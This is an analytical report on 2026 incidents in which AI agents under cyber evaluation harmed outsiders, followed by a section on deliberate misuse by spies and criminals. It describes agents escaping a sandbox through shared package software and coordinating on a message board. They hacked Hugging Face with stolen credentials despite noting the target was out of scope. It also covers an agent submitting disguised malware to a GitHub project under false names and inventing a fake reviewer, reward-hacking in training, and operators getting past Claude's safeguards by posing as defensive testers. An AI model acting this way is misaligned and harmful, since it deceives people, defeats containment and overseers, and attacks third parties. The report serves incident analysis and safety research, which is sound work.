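The rate is difficult to use because Irregular did not define "advanced" or give the total number of incidents or simulations. Anthropic's July count of six affected runs in 141,006, about one in 23,500, is compatible with Irregular's figure but covers a different set of tests.

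The main dispute is over whether there was one incident or several. Irregular wrote that all the later disclosures concerned "the same underlying issue" as the one from 30 July, that this issue came from a single evaluation scenario, and that the cases were "not materially separate incidents". In the same post, it described internet access as a problem behind many different incidents at multiple organisations. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer science professor at the University of Surrey, who replied, "Both cannot be true," and added that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

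Part of the record supports Irregular's claim. OpenAI and Anthropic described the same kind of mix-up over a name, and Irregular confirmed that models from several customers were involved in that incident. Competing developers' models may therefore have broken into one little-known company because of the same unlucky choice of name. Meta's statement is too short to show whether its case belongs here, although Irregular implies that it does.

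The claim does not fit Anthropic's other incidents. Anthropic reported that its three July incidents each involved a different fictional scenario, and the January incident involved yet another. All four scenarios had the same builder and an unintended internet connection. A better name would have prevented only the first incident, while closing the connection would have prevented all four. If there was one underlying issue, it was the open connection, which was not confined to a single scenario.

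Woodward also objected to Irregular's explanation for the matching name. The post attributed the match to human oversight, noted that the domain was obscure, and warned that new domains can appear after engineers have designed a test. Woodward called these a process failure, an unavoidable limitation and a matter of timing, and said that only one could be the actual cause. Irregular's plan to recheck names continually would directly address only the timing problem.

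Irregular promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely, including standards for internet access. It gave no publication date, and no white paper appears to have come out by early December 2026.

### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and in an alignment failure the model itself behaves in ways its developer does not want. The judgement was reasonable, because the models had instructions to attack and false information about their surroundings, and they kept to their assigned task. Anthropic found no sign that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own.

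But the judgement relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and Anthropic said in September that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. It now attributes the incidents to the configuration error and two alignment problems, biased reasoning and recklessness. In biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean that a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

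To test for bias, Anthropic took the responses Mythos 5 had received from the systems it contacted and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of them to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions. The research model showed a smaller gap, 66 per cent against 31, over the period when it was debating the question. Both models could recognise the real internet but mostly failed to do so during a task.

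A second experiment tested whether the false belief caused the behaviour. Anthropic reran the episode from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead in about 45 per cent of reruns, roughly the same as before. It stopped using that route only when a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

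Opus 4.7 had a different false belief. When Anthropic paused the run to ask, it usually answered that the company was real but that the model had permission. It hardly ever considered whether anyone had given that permission. A record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed its behaviour. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which the model touched the site from about 69 per cent to 23 per cent, and in most of those it only read data. An explicit refusal from the operator cut the share to zero.

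These experiments have limits. The reruns started partway through and included the model's earlier steps, which may have encouraged it to continue. AI graders did much of the scoring, and Anthropic was investigating its own products. Comparisons between versions of the same rerun are more reliable than any single percentage.

Anthropic built a simulated test with a similar fault, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 33 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 22 per cent for Opus 4.7. The software running the test was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The models that misbehaved also tended to write, correctly, that the environment was fake. Even so, the large differences between models also suggest that the configuration was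 not the only cause.

Some of the difference comes from Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. Only one had been trained on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. The other did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out those tasks was a mistake and probably made the model less aligned. An alignment failure can therefore have an ordinary operational cause, which makes the July distinction less clear than it sounded.

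The July judgement was right about what to fix first, because a closed network would have protected the outsiders whatever the models did. It also fits the January incident fairly well, since that model tried to quit eight times. It fits Mythos 5 poorly, because that model identified the harm in writing before it went ahead, and stronger evidence that the harm was real barely changed what it did.

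By September, Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation with access to transcripts and staff. The agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended. As of early December, METR does not appear to have published any conclusions about the incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, was a separate and fairly light exercise based solely on that risk report.

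Anthropic now asks outside testers who run its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed, check that the task can be solved, and monitor runs live. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the engineers are wrong about the network, the claim misleads the agent, but the instruction still applies.

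Even a correct instruction may lose its effect over a long run. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. The affected runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a sentence in the opening prompt would have had to remain effective for hundreds or thousands of turns.

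## Cases in which the model went beyond its task

In the accidents during Irregular's tests, the agents used an internet connection that engineers had left open by mistake. Two other incidents from July 2026 are harder to call accidents. OpenAI's agents escaped a closed sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, and an agent that AISI was testing tried to trick a real programmer into accepting malicious code. No human wanted either outcome, but the agents worked towards them step by step for many hours.

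Both incidents still qualify under the usual definition of accident risk. But suppose the furniture maker hires a human tester who knows that the shop next door is off limits and breaks into it anyway. The furniture maker did not want this either, but few people would call it an accident, because the tester did it on purpose. It is less clear what to call the same act by an AI agent.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

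OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a particular flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a flag. The instructions ruled out other methods.

Two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with filters on. The other was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents. OpenAI had turned off the misuse classifiers for both. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they all relied on the same software for installing packages. Agents found flaws in this software and used them to reach the internet. They also used the software to leave each other messages.

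OpenAI later published a technical report that traces the problem back to training runs in the spring.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training cannot reach the files its task depends on. It tries to get online through the shared software and fails. |
| 12 May | Another agent leaves a note in the shared software, asking other agents for a missing file. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the shared software. An OpenAI team notices some of this activity. |
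| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator rights over the shared software. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the run. The on-call staff advise that it does not have to stop. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocks the shared software offline. Staff discover the takeover and start to rebuild. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents find another flaw, reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
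| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials on a public page and shares them. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, and took full control of at least one underlying machine. They took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the change never went live. In July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used four people's accounts on four other services. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face did not know who the intruder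 was when it disclosed the break-in, and it reported the break-in to the police.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, had not been solved by any model. These 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A task that no model has solved could still have a solution, but ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be attacked in the intended way.

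Training had also taught the models to look for other ways to complete tasks. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing it. The agent found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this general kind of cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common over the training runs that produced the research model.

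### What the agents wrote about permission

OpenAI's first statement described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. The agents' recorded reasoning contradicts Fortune (2026), which used the early evidence to conclude that the models "may not have even considered the work 'cheating'".

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 transcripts. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research model.

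One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. Unlike Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's reruns, these agents knew they did not have permission.

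The investigators based that finding on a check of between 10 and 30 transcripts, and they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They warn that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which might have made their account too charitable.

The agents had already worked out how to produce flags without breaking into anything, but they went ahead with the attack because they believed an automated grader would check their method and fail them. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in how the grader worked, and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI used no grader of that kind, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed without the attack.

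A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and did not take part. Another chose not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks", but kept using stolen credentials. A third proposed on the message board that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another agent vetoed the email as unwanted contact with a real person, and the third agent obeyed. At most six agents considered telling a human about any of this, and none tried.

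### The AISI incident

AISI's test began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, and used two cyber ranges. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so no agent had to escape from a sandbox. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those attempts, and Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19.

GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in a single run, so the other nine affected runs must have been Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 therefore took such actions in 21 per cent of its 43 runs, compared with 3 per cent of 35 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in their combined 44 runs.

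In the most serious case, Mythos 5 searched the internet for words related to its task and found an unconnected project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It proposed a change to the project that looked like a bug fix but contained malware, and emailed the two maintainers under false names. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, warned a maintainer. Mythos 5 publicly denied that its code was harmful and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong.

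The maintainer rejected the change. AISI found no resulting harm, but the agent briefly gained access to a closed environment where a suspicious outsider was testing the code. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

AISI attributes the behaviour partly to the agent's persistence at a hard task. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended scope. The mistake explains only some of the behaviour, since the agent also went beyond the scope in runs where it had everything it needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. It also had no monitoring designed to follow the test live. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July.

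AISI calls the evidence so far on whether the agent knew its targets were real "a mixed picture". iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) quotes the agent's reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", but adds that the agent still seems to have thought the two developers were part of the exercise. Somebody who believes that may see deceiving the developers as like bluffing in a game. The same model had made a similar mistake in one of Anthropic's tests.

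AISI said in August that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. METR does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, and its work with Redwood covers only the OpenAI case. Anthropic said in September it planned its own assessment of the AISI transcripts.

### Three readings

One reading is that these cases were accidents on the evaluators' part. OpenAI expected its sandbox to contain the agents, and its staff then made mistakes that let the problem grow. They let the run continue on 27 June. When staff discovered the takeover on 5 July, the incident-response leaders did not grasp how much the agents were communicating, and testing resumed two days later. AISI gave some of its agents a faulty prompt. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, supports part of this reading in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. "You ask an AI system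 to hack, and it hacks," she says, and she thinks talk of an AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind an incident.

On this view, what the agents wrote about permission matters little. An agent that cheats on a badly designed test is like the cleaning robot that knocks over the vase. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also focuses on the evaluators. He told Scientific American that the recent incidents involved different failures, but that in all of them the agents "weren't being monitored". That is slightly too strong for OpenAI, whose monitoring raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, though staff underestimated them.

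The differences between agents are hard to explain if these cases were accidents. In AISI's tests, all seven models had open internet access and the same gaps in their instructions, but one model took 17 of the 19 actions. At OpenAI, at least one agent on the message board declined to join the attack.

These differences are the best argument for the second reading, that the model misbehaved. OpenAI's agents restated a rule in their own words and then broke it. The vetoed email shows that they also understood ethical limits and sometimes applied them. In the AISI case, the agent could have withdrawn its code when Demir objected in public, but it invented a witness instead. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, points out that agents from several developers have repeatedly taken unauthorised routes when these looked useful. He suspects that the problem is hard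 to fix, since it persists even though the developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent it.

"Misconduct" can mean that a model broke a rule it could recognise, whether or not it deserves blame or has feelings about what it does. The models may have learned to do this from OpenAI's training, which sometimes rewarded them for going around obstacles. OpenAI had also trained them to cooperate, and 25 of the 100 agents in the sample joined the attack at least partly because another agent had given them a job. This training makes OpenAI partly responsible, but the agents' behaviour still counts as misconduct, just as an employee who learns to cut corners in a bad workplace still does so deliberately.

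The AISI case is weaker evidence of misconduct, because AISI had set no explicit rule about people on the internet. If Mythos 5 believed that the developers were characters in the exercise, it badly misjudged the facts, and it is harder to say that it knowingly broke a rule. Its efforts to hide its actions are poor evidence either way, because an attacker in a realistic exercise would do the same.

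The third reading is that both incidents were a foreseeable result of how the evaluators designed the tests. Unlike the accident reading, it does not require anyone to have made a mistake, because a test could go exactly to plan and still harm outsiders. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the classifiers. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under those conditions. AISI also knew how capable such models were, having already reported that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, succeeded on 73 per cent of its expert-level challenges. AISI says that it once judged the risk of internet access acceptable and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

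The incident became more foreseeable to OpenAI over time. In early May, a single failed attempt to get online gave little warning. By 7 July, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over the shared software. It then launched tens of thousands of new agents on a test whose makers thought many of the tasks were impossible, and gave some of those agents enough budget to run for days.

Hindsight makes events look more predictable than they were. AISI says that it did not anticipate behaviour this severe, and 112 of its 122 runs showed none. But an evaluator can foresee a danger by expecting the general kind of harm. AISI did not have to predict a fake reviewer on GitHub to see that an agent with instructions to hack, no filters and an open connection might attack a stranger. OpenAI's disclosure four days earlier had also shown that agents would target outsiders to pass a test, although the details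 about unsolved tasks came out only in August.

Of the three readings, the design one fits the AISI case best, because the main risk factors there were deliberate choices. In the OpenAI case, the agent's written reasoning makes the misconduct reading hard to avoid, but this does not rule out the other two, since an agent can break a rule in a test whose designers should have expected it to try.

### Evidence that would separate the readings

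The readings lead to different predictions about what would happen if an evaluator changed one part of the test and reran it in a sealed copy of the internet.

| Finding | Reading it would favour |
|---|---|
| Agents stay in scope once engineers correct the faulty prompt or the particular software flaw | Accident by the evaluator |
| Agents break a clear rule on tasks they can solve, while writing that the target is real | Misconduct by the model |
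| Most capable models overstep when a task is impossible and a route out exists | Foreseeable result of the design |
| Planning records show that staff knew of the danger before the test | Foreseeable result of the design |

Some evidence of this kind comes from a test that OpenAI built after the incident to measure how readily its models attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the attack rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI gave the models the instructions and surrounding software that its public products use. This supports the design reading, because OpenAI could have used something similar in July. It also shows that the models can avoid such attacks when their instructions encourage it. OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the experiments did not measure how much a clear rule would achieve by itself.

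In AISI's comparison, Mythos 5 went beyond its task much more often than the other models, which suggests misconduct. But the Mythos 5 runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub for other agents, and later agents found and used them, so one bad run could have led to several more. The comparison would also be weaker evidence of misconduct if the faulty prompts had gone mostly to Mythos 5.

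A better experiment would give every model the same four versions of a task: solvable and impossible, each with and without a clear rule against leaving the test. If overstepping depends mostly on whether the task is impossible, evaluators can prevent much of it by checking their tasks. If models still overstep on solvable tasks with a clear rule, the problem lies mainly in the model. Evaluators would also have to vary the evidence that the targets are real, as Anthropic did in its reruns, to find out whether a false belief about the targets explains the behaviour.

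This experiment is difficult to run on the research model, the one that matters most, because OpenAI stopped all use of it and its derivatives on 25 July as a containment measure. Wijk and colleagues could not put new questions to the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had just attacked another company, but investigators with transcripts of its actions cannot test how it would have behaved under other conditions.

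METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

To establish what the evaluators knew, an investigator would need internal messages and the reasons for decisions such as the one on 27 June. Access to models would not be enough. OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's own investigation process. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents, and accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

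### What a record of human intent leaves out

An incident database that records only whether a person meant harm would classify both cases the same way as an accident caused by a loose cable. The table compares the two cases with the furniture maker's overlooked internet link.

| Question | Overlooked link | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a person intend the harm? | No | No | No |
| How did the agent reach outsiders? | Through the link | By finding flaws in shared software | Through permitted internet access |
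| Did the agent think its target was out of scope? | No | Yes, in many of the transcripts examined | Uncertain |
| What happened when something blocked it? | Nothing did | Agents found another way out | The agent denied wrongdoing and kept trying |

Only the first row concerns human intent, and it is the same in all three columns. The last row matters most for prevention. With an ordinary configuration error, the danger is gone once the engineers remove the overlooked link. OpenAI also removed the flaw it had discovered, but agents kept searching and were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt software came online, through a flaw that nobody had known about.

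Sharing discoveries also increases the number of agents likely to escape. Suppose that 1,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. On average, one agent gets out if each works alone, but about 632 get out if a successful agent tells all the others and they follow. Real agents are less uniform, but the July attack had the same pattern. One agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face early on 11 July, and hundreds of others had joined in by the afternoon.

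The label "malfunction" doesn't fit either. The OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, justifies its classification by saying that the AISI agent "malfunctioned". The word suggests a machine that isn't working properly, but the agent's hacking skills worked well enough to be dangerous. The danger here grows with competence, as Chin's scheme allows, and a more skilful agent with the same aim might have fooled the maintainer.

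The MIT risk repository comes closer because it allows for intentional risks caused by an AI system, but its coders would have to know what Mythos 5 expected, which AISI cannot yet establish. Coders could avoid some of this difficulty by recording whether the agent had a rule, whether it mentioned the rule in its reasoning, and whether it looked for a new route after something blocked the old one. Readers could then distinguish OpenAI's case from an overlooked link without deciding whether a model can intend anything.

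An act that the agent chose as a means to an end can therefore still be an accident for the evaluator, who did not want it. Calling the incident an accident in this sense doesn't excuse the evaluator, and neither does calling it the model's misconduct, which could easily become an excuse for a careless test. As Martin puts it, agents are "created by humans and they're tasked by humans". AISI concluded from its own case that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries.

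## Deliberate misuse by malicious actors

In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and AISI used stolen credentials and false names, although no one wanted them to. Spies and criminals deliberately get AI models to do similar things. Developers ban these users when they catch them and describe some cases in threat reports, which provide much of the public evidence about misuse.

### How to estimate misuse risk

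An analysis of misuse risk starts with who the actor is, what they want and what they can already do. The analyst then estimates how much an AI model would add to those abilities. A spy agency that wants a ministry's emails already employs skilled hackers, so a model mainly saves it time. An untrained thief who wants a furniture maker's customer records might be unable to get them without a model.

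These answers feed into a formula for the harm to expect over a period such as a year:

Expected misuse harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 200 criminals attack small shops, and a developer then releases a model that helps them.

| Factor | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 200 | 300 |
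| Attempts per actor each year | 50 | 200 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 2% |
| Harm per success | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Expected harm each year | £2 million | £24 million |

The model raises the harm from £2 million to £24 million a year. The number of criminals grows by half, each makes four times as many attempts, and each attempt is twice as likely to succeed, which together multiply the harm by 12. But if the criminals could already download a rival model that would bring the total to £18 million, this release adds only £6 million.

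It is best to calculate expected harm separately for each kind of actor. Two state groups that each attack 15 organisations, with a 10 per cent chance of success and £5 million of harm per success, would cause £15 million of expected harm from just 30 attempts. The factors also affect each other. For example, many attempts may prompt shops to improve their security, which lowers the chance of success.

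Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses "uplift" to mean the extra harm that AI makes possible, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of attacks. Greater speed and scale mainly increase the number of attempts, while greater depth can make an attempt more likely to succeed or more harmful.

Anthropic also gives banned users a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds components for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact instead of multiplying them. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, explain this choice with the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally gets a coding agent to produce a self-spreading exploit. The user has no bad intent, so a multiplied score would be zero even though the exploit exists. An added score still flags the case, but it does not predict whether an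 attack will succeed, so it is better for deciding which accounts to investigate than for estimating harm. The misuse formula would also give zero here, which is correct for misuse risk, because the exploit poses an accident risk until somebody decides to use it.

Guru and colleagues scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that year to 56 per cent in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase. Most users wanted help with preparation, and 560 used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, and they had the highest average scores of any group.

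An actor's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of its score (0.28), accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation. This fits the idea that a model can make up for missing skill. But the sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail, so the most skilful hackers may be missing.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

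People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploration to attack. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including looking for weaknesses and sorting through stolen data. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and a human operator for two to ten minutes. In a case Anthropic had identified in June 2025, people still closely directed the operation.

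Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but did not give a number. If there were between three and five, the success rate was roughly 10 to 17 per cent. Most attempts failed, but each one took the operators little time, and the breached targets included government agencies and major technology companies. The operators also had to check Claude's exaggerated reports, which included credentials that did not work and public information presented as important discoveries.

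The 80 to 90 per cent figure is Anthropic's own estimate of how the work was divided. It does not measure uplift, because a well-funded state group might have broken into the same organisations with more staff and more time. The group relied mostly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools, so the model seems to have added labour more than new methods. The group received the maximum score of 100 from Guru and colleagues, although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk actors. It differed from them in how much of the attack it let the agent carry out without help.

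The full report confirms that the operators posed as legitimate security testers, telling Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing. This story got around Claude's training against causing harm until the sustained activity triggered detection. Anthropic has not published the conversations, so the public cannot check its account of what the operators wrote. A real contracted evaluator would have truthfully made much the same claim, so the claim alone could not distinguish the operators from legitimate testers.

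### Misuse in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table gives four of its hacking cases.

| Actor | Apparent aim | Targets | Some reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage group with Russian links | Intelligence on Ukraine and military drones | More than 20 organisations | Over 300,000 national identity records from a North African authority |
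| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Extortion and resale of data | Companies in many industries | Over a terabyte of data from one technology provider |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Espionage and new exploits | About 50 organisations | Student data from an education company and citizen records from a government agency |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Political | European parties, media and think tanks | About 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |

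Anthropic judges that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators even a year earlier. The hacktivist's case supports this most clearly, since one person attacked many organisations. However, there is no comparison with similar attackers who lacked AI. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases, so these cases do not show how often ordinary misuse succeeds.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, the most capable models it offers. The criminals and spies it caught had used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Yet Mythos 5 caused some of the worst testing accidents of the summer. Safeguards would explain this difference if they keep malicious users from using the strongest models' hacking skills but let evaluators use them freely. Anthropic credits its safeguards, but its findings cover only the misuse it detected.

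Evaluators can also become a route to misuse. A Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI vendor's evaluation sandbox into revealing credentials, including the vendor's keys for several developers' models, and then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The criminal's stated goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model, but more than a dozen approaches all failed. Had one worked, an evaluator's poor security would have given the capability to someone who already intended to misuse it. In the formula, such a theft could raise the chance of success for every later attack.

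Some people switch between attacking and testing. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. Those rewards would make this person look like a helpful researcher.

Misuse also includes propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russian operators set up a fake research centre and hired people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The staff did their research in good faith, so it is hard to infer the purpose of work in such an operation from the intentions of the person doing it.

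### Attack systems in real use

Some of the best evidence from late 2026 comes from Google's threat researchers, who found an exposed server running a hacking system called exploit_agent (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Without a person directing each step, the system looked for recently fixed software flaws and tried to attack computers that did not yet have the fix. The server also held data stolen from victims. Its operator seemed particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

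Google observed a second system, CAIRN, in intrusions against organisations including some in the US aerospace sector. Attackers also used a tool based on PentAGI, a public framework for hacking agents, to scan organisations across Asia for weaknesses. Anthropic had noted in September that anyone who downloads such a framework gets much of what the 2025 espionage group built for itself.

Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) shows that attackers use autonomous systems against real organisations, but it contains little about results and does not disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had broken into. Google also has a commercial interest in the claim in the title, because the publication promotes its AI defence service. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, was more measured, saying that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues",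 but faster and on a larger scale. If so, the main change is that each attacker makes more attempts, and organisations that install updates promptly remain much harder targets.

### What vulnerability counts can show

Each threat report covers only what one company can see, so figures on software flaws seem to be a useful check on them. Publicly recorded flaws receive a standard identifier called a CVE number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 of them for the year as of 13 November 2026. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had a slightly lower count for 2026 and counted 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck listed 1,363 flaws as exploited in 2026, about 1.4 per cent of its total.

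The jump in recorded flaws mostly reflects more searching. Loupia (2026) reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI. Many of these researchers want the flaws repaired. The doubling in recorded flaws therefore does not mean that misuse has doubled, and it may even reduce later misuse if companies can repair the flaws fast enough.

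The share of flaws that attackers exploit fell to 1.4 per cent in the first half of 2026, from 1.9 per cent a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3 per cent, close to the rate for all flaws. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 0.7 to 2.2 per cent. Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that a VulnCheck researcher had concluded that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

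But even if the share of flaws that are exploited stays steady, the number exploited grows as the total grows. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, about 83 a month. If its November figure counts the same thing, the rate since then has been more than 190 a month. Google's count is much smaller but also rose, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 from January to August 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Attackers are also exploiting flaws sooner after publication. According to VulnCheck, the median time fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

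One of Google's examples shows how defensive work can contribute to misuse. A security company's AI agent discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more within a week. Publication also lets customers know that they need to protect themselves, so the example does not show that the researchers should have kept the flaw secret.

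Even the number of exploited flaws is a poor measure of AI misuse. It does not show whether the attackers used AI, and it counts a flaw once whether it leads to one break-in or ten thousand. It also leaves out break-ins that need no software flaw, such as those that begin with compromised credentials, as most of the intrusions by the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did. Attackers have had little time to exploit many of the flaws recorded in 2026, so the final share exploited may be higher than 1.4 per cent. The number also does not separate misuse from accident, because either a thief or an evaluator's stray agent can exploit a flaw. In terms of the formula, the figures are weak evidence of a rise in successful attacks, but they give no estimate of the number of actors or the harm from each success.

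### Five differences between misuse and accident

A testing accident involves an evaluator and an agent, and the two can behave very differently. The table compares each with a typical malicious actor.

| Point | Malicious actor | Evaluator in the 2026 accidents | Agent in the 2026 accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of victim | Picks victims for their value or weak security | Chose no real victim | Attacked whoever seemed useful for the task |
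| Concealment | Hides from the victim and the developer | Often did not know there was anything to hide | Used false names in at least one case |
| Response to safeguards | Looks for a way around them | Switched off some by agreement and later strengthened others | Sometimes looked for another route |
| Persistence after failure | Tries another method or victim | Usually paused testing after recognising the harm | Often continued for hours |
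| Willingness to disclose | Stays silent, or publicises the theft to extort money | Published an account and tried to reach victims | Rarely considered telling a person |

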